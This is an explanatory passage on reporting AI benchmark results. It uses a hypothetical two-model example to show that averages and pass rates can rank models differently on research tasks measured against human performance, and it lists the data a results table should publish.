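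Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, uses human performance as the pass threshold for AI research tasks with continuous scores. According to METR, each task has a score that a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours, and the model passes if it beats that score.

An average could give a different impression. Suppose two models attempt five such tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 is the result of 40 hours of human work:

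| Model | Scores on the five tasks | Average | Tasks at or above the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| T | 1.5, 1.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.78 | 2 |

S has the higher average, but only T already matches a week of human work on some tasks. A safety team that looked only at the average might worry about the wrong model, while looking only at passes would hide how close S is to passing on all five. Both results should prompt a closer look, and which is more worrying depends on whether the danger requires one strong skill or all five together.

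### What a results table needs

No published summary can suit all of these readers, but a benchmark can publish enough for each of them to calculate their own:

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The score of every attempt at every task | Apply their own repair costs and task weights, and compare two models task by task |
| A threshold fixed before testing, with the reason for it | Check that nobody chose it to favour a model |
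| The success curve | See whether another threshold would change the ranking |
| The score of an agent that does nothing | Separate real progress from credit that any agent would get |
| Error bars that treat repeated attempts at a task as related | Judge whether a lead could be luck |
| The cost and time limit of each attempt | Calculate the cost of a success |

The per-task scores matter most, because readers can calculate the curve, the average and any pass rate from them. A file of these scores would be small, with only 1,155 entries for the 15 models and 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Ten of those runs have no score, and the benchmark counts unscored tasks as 0 in its category averages. If the file marked them as missing, readers could decide for themselves whether to count them as 0.
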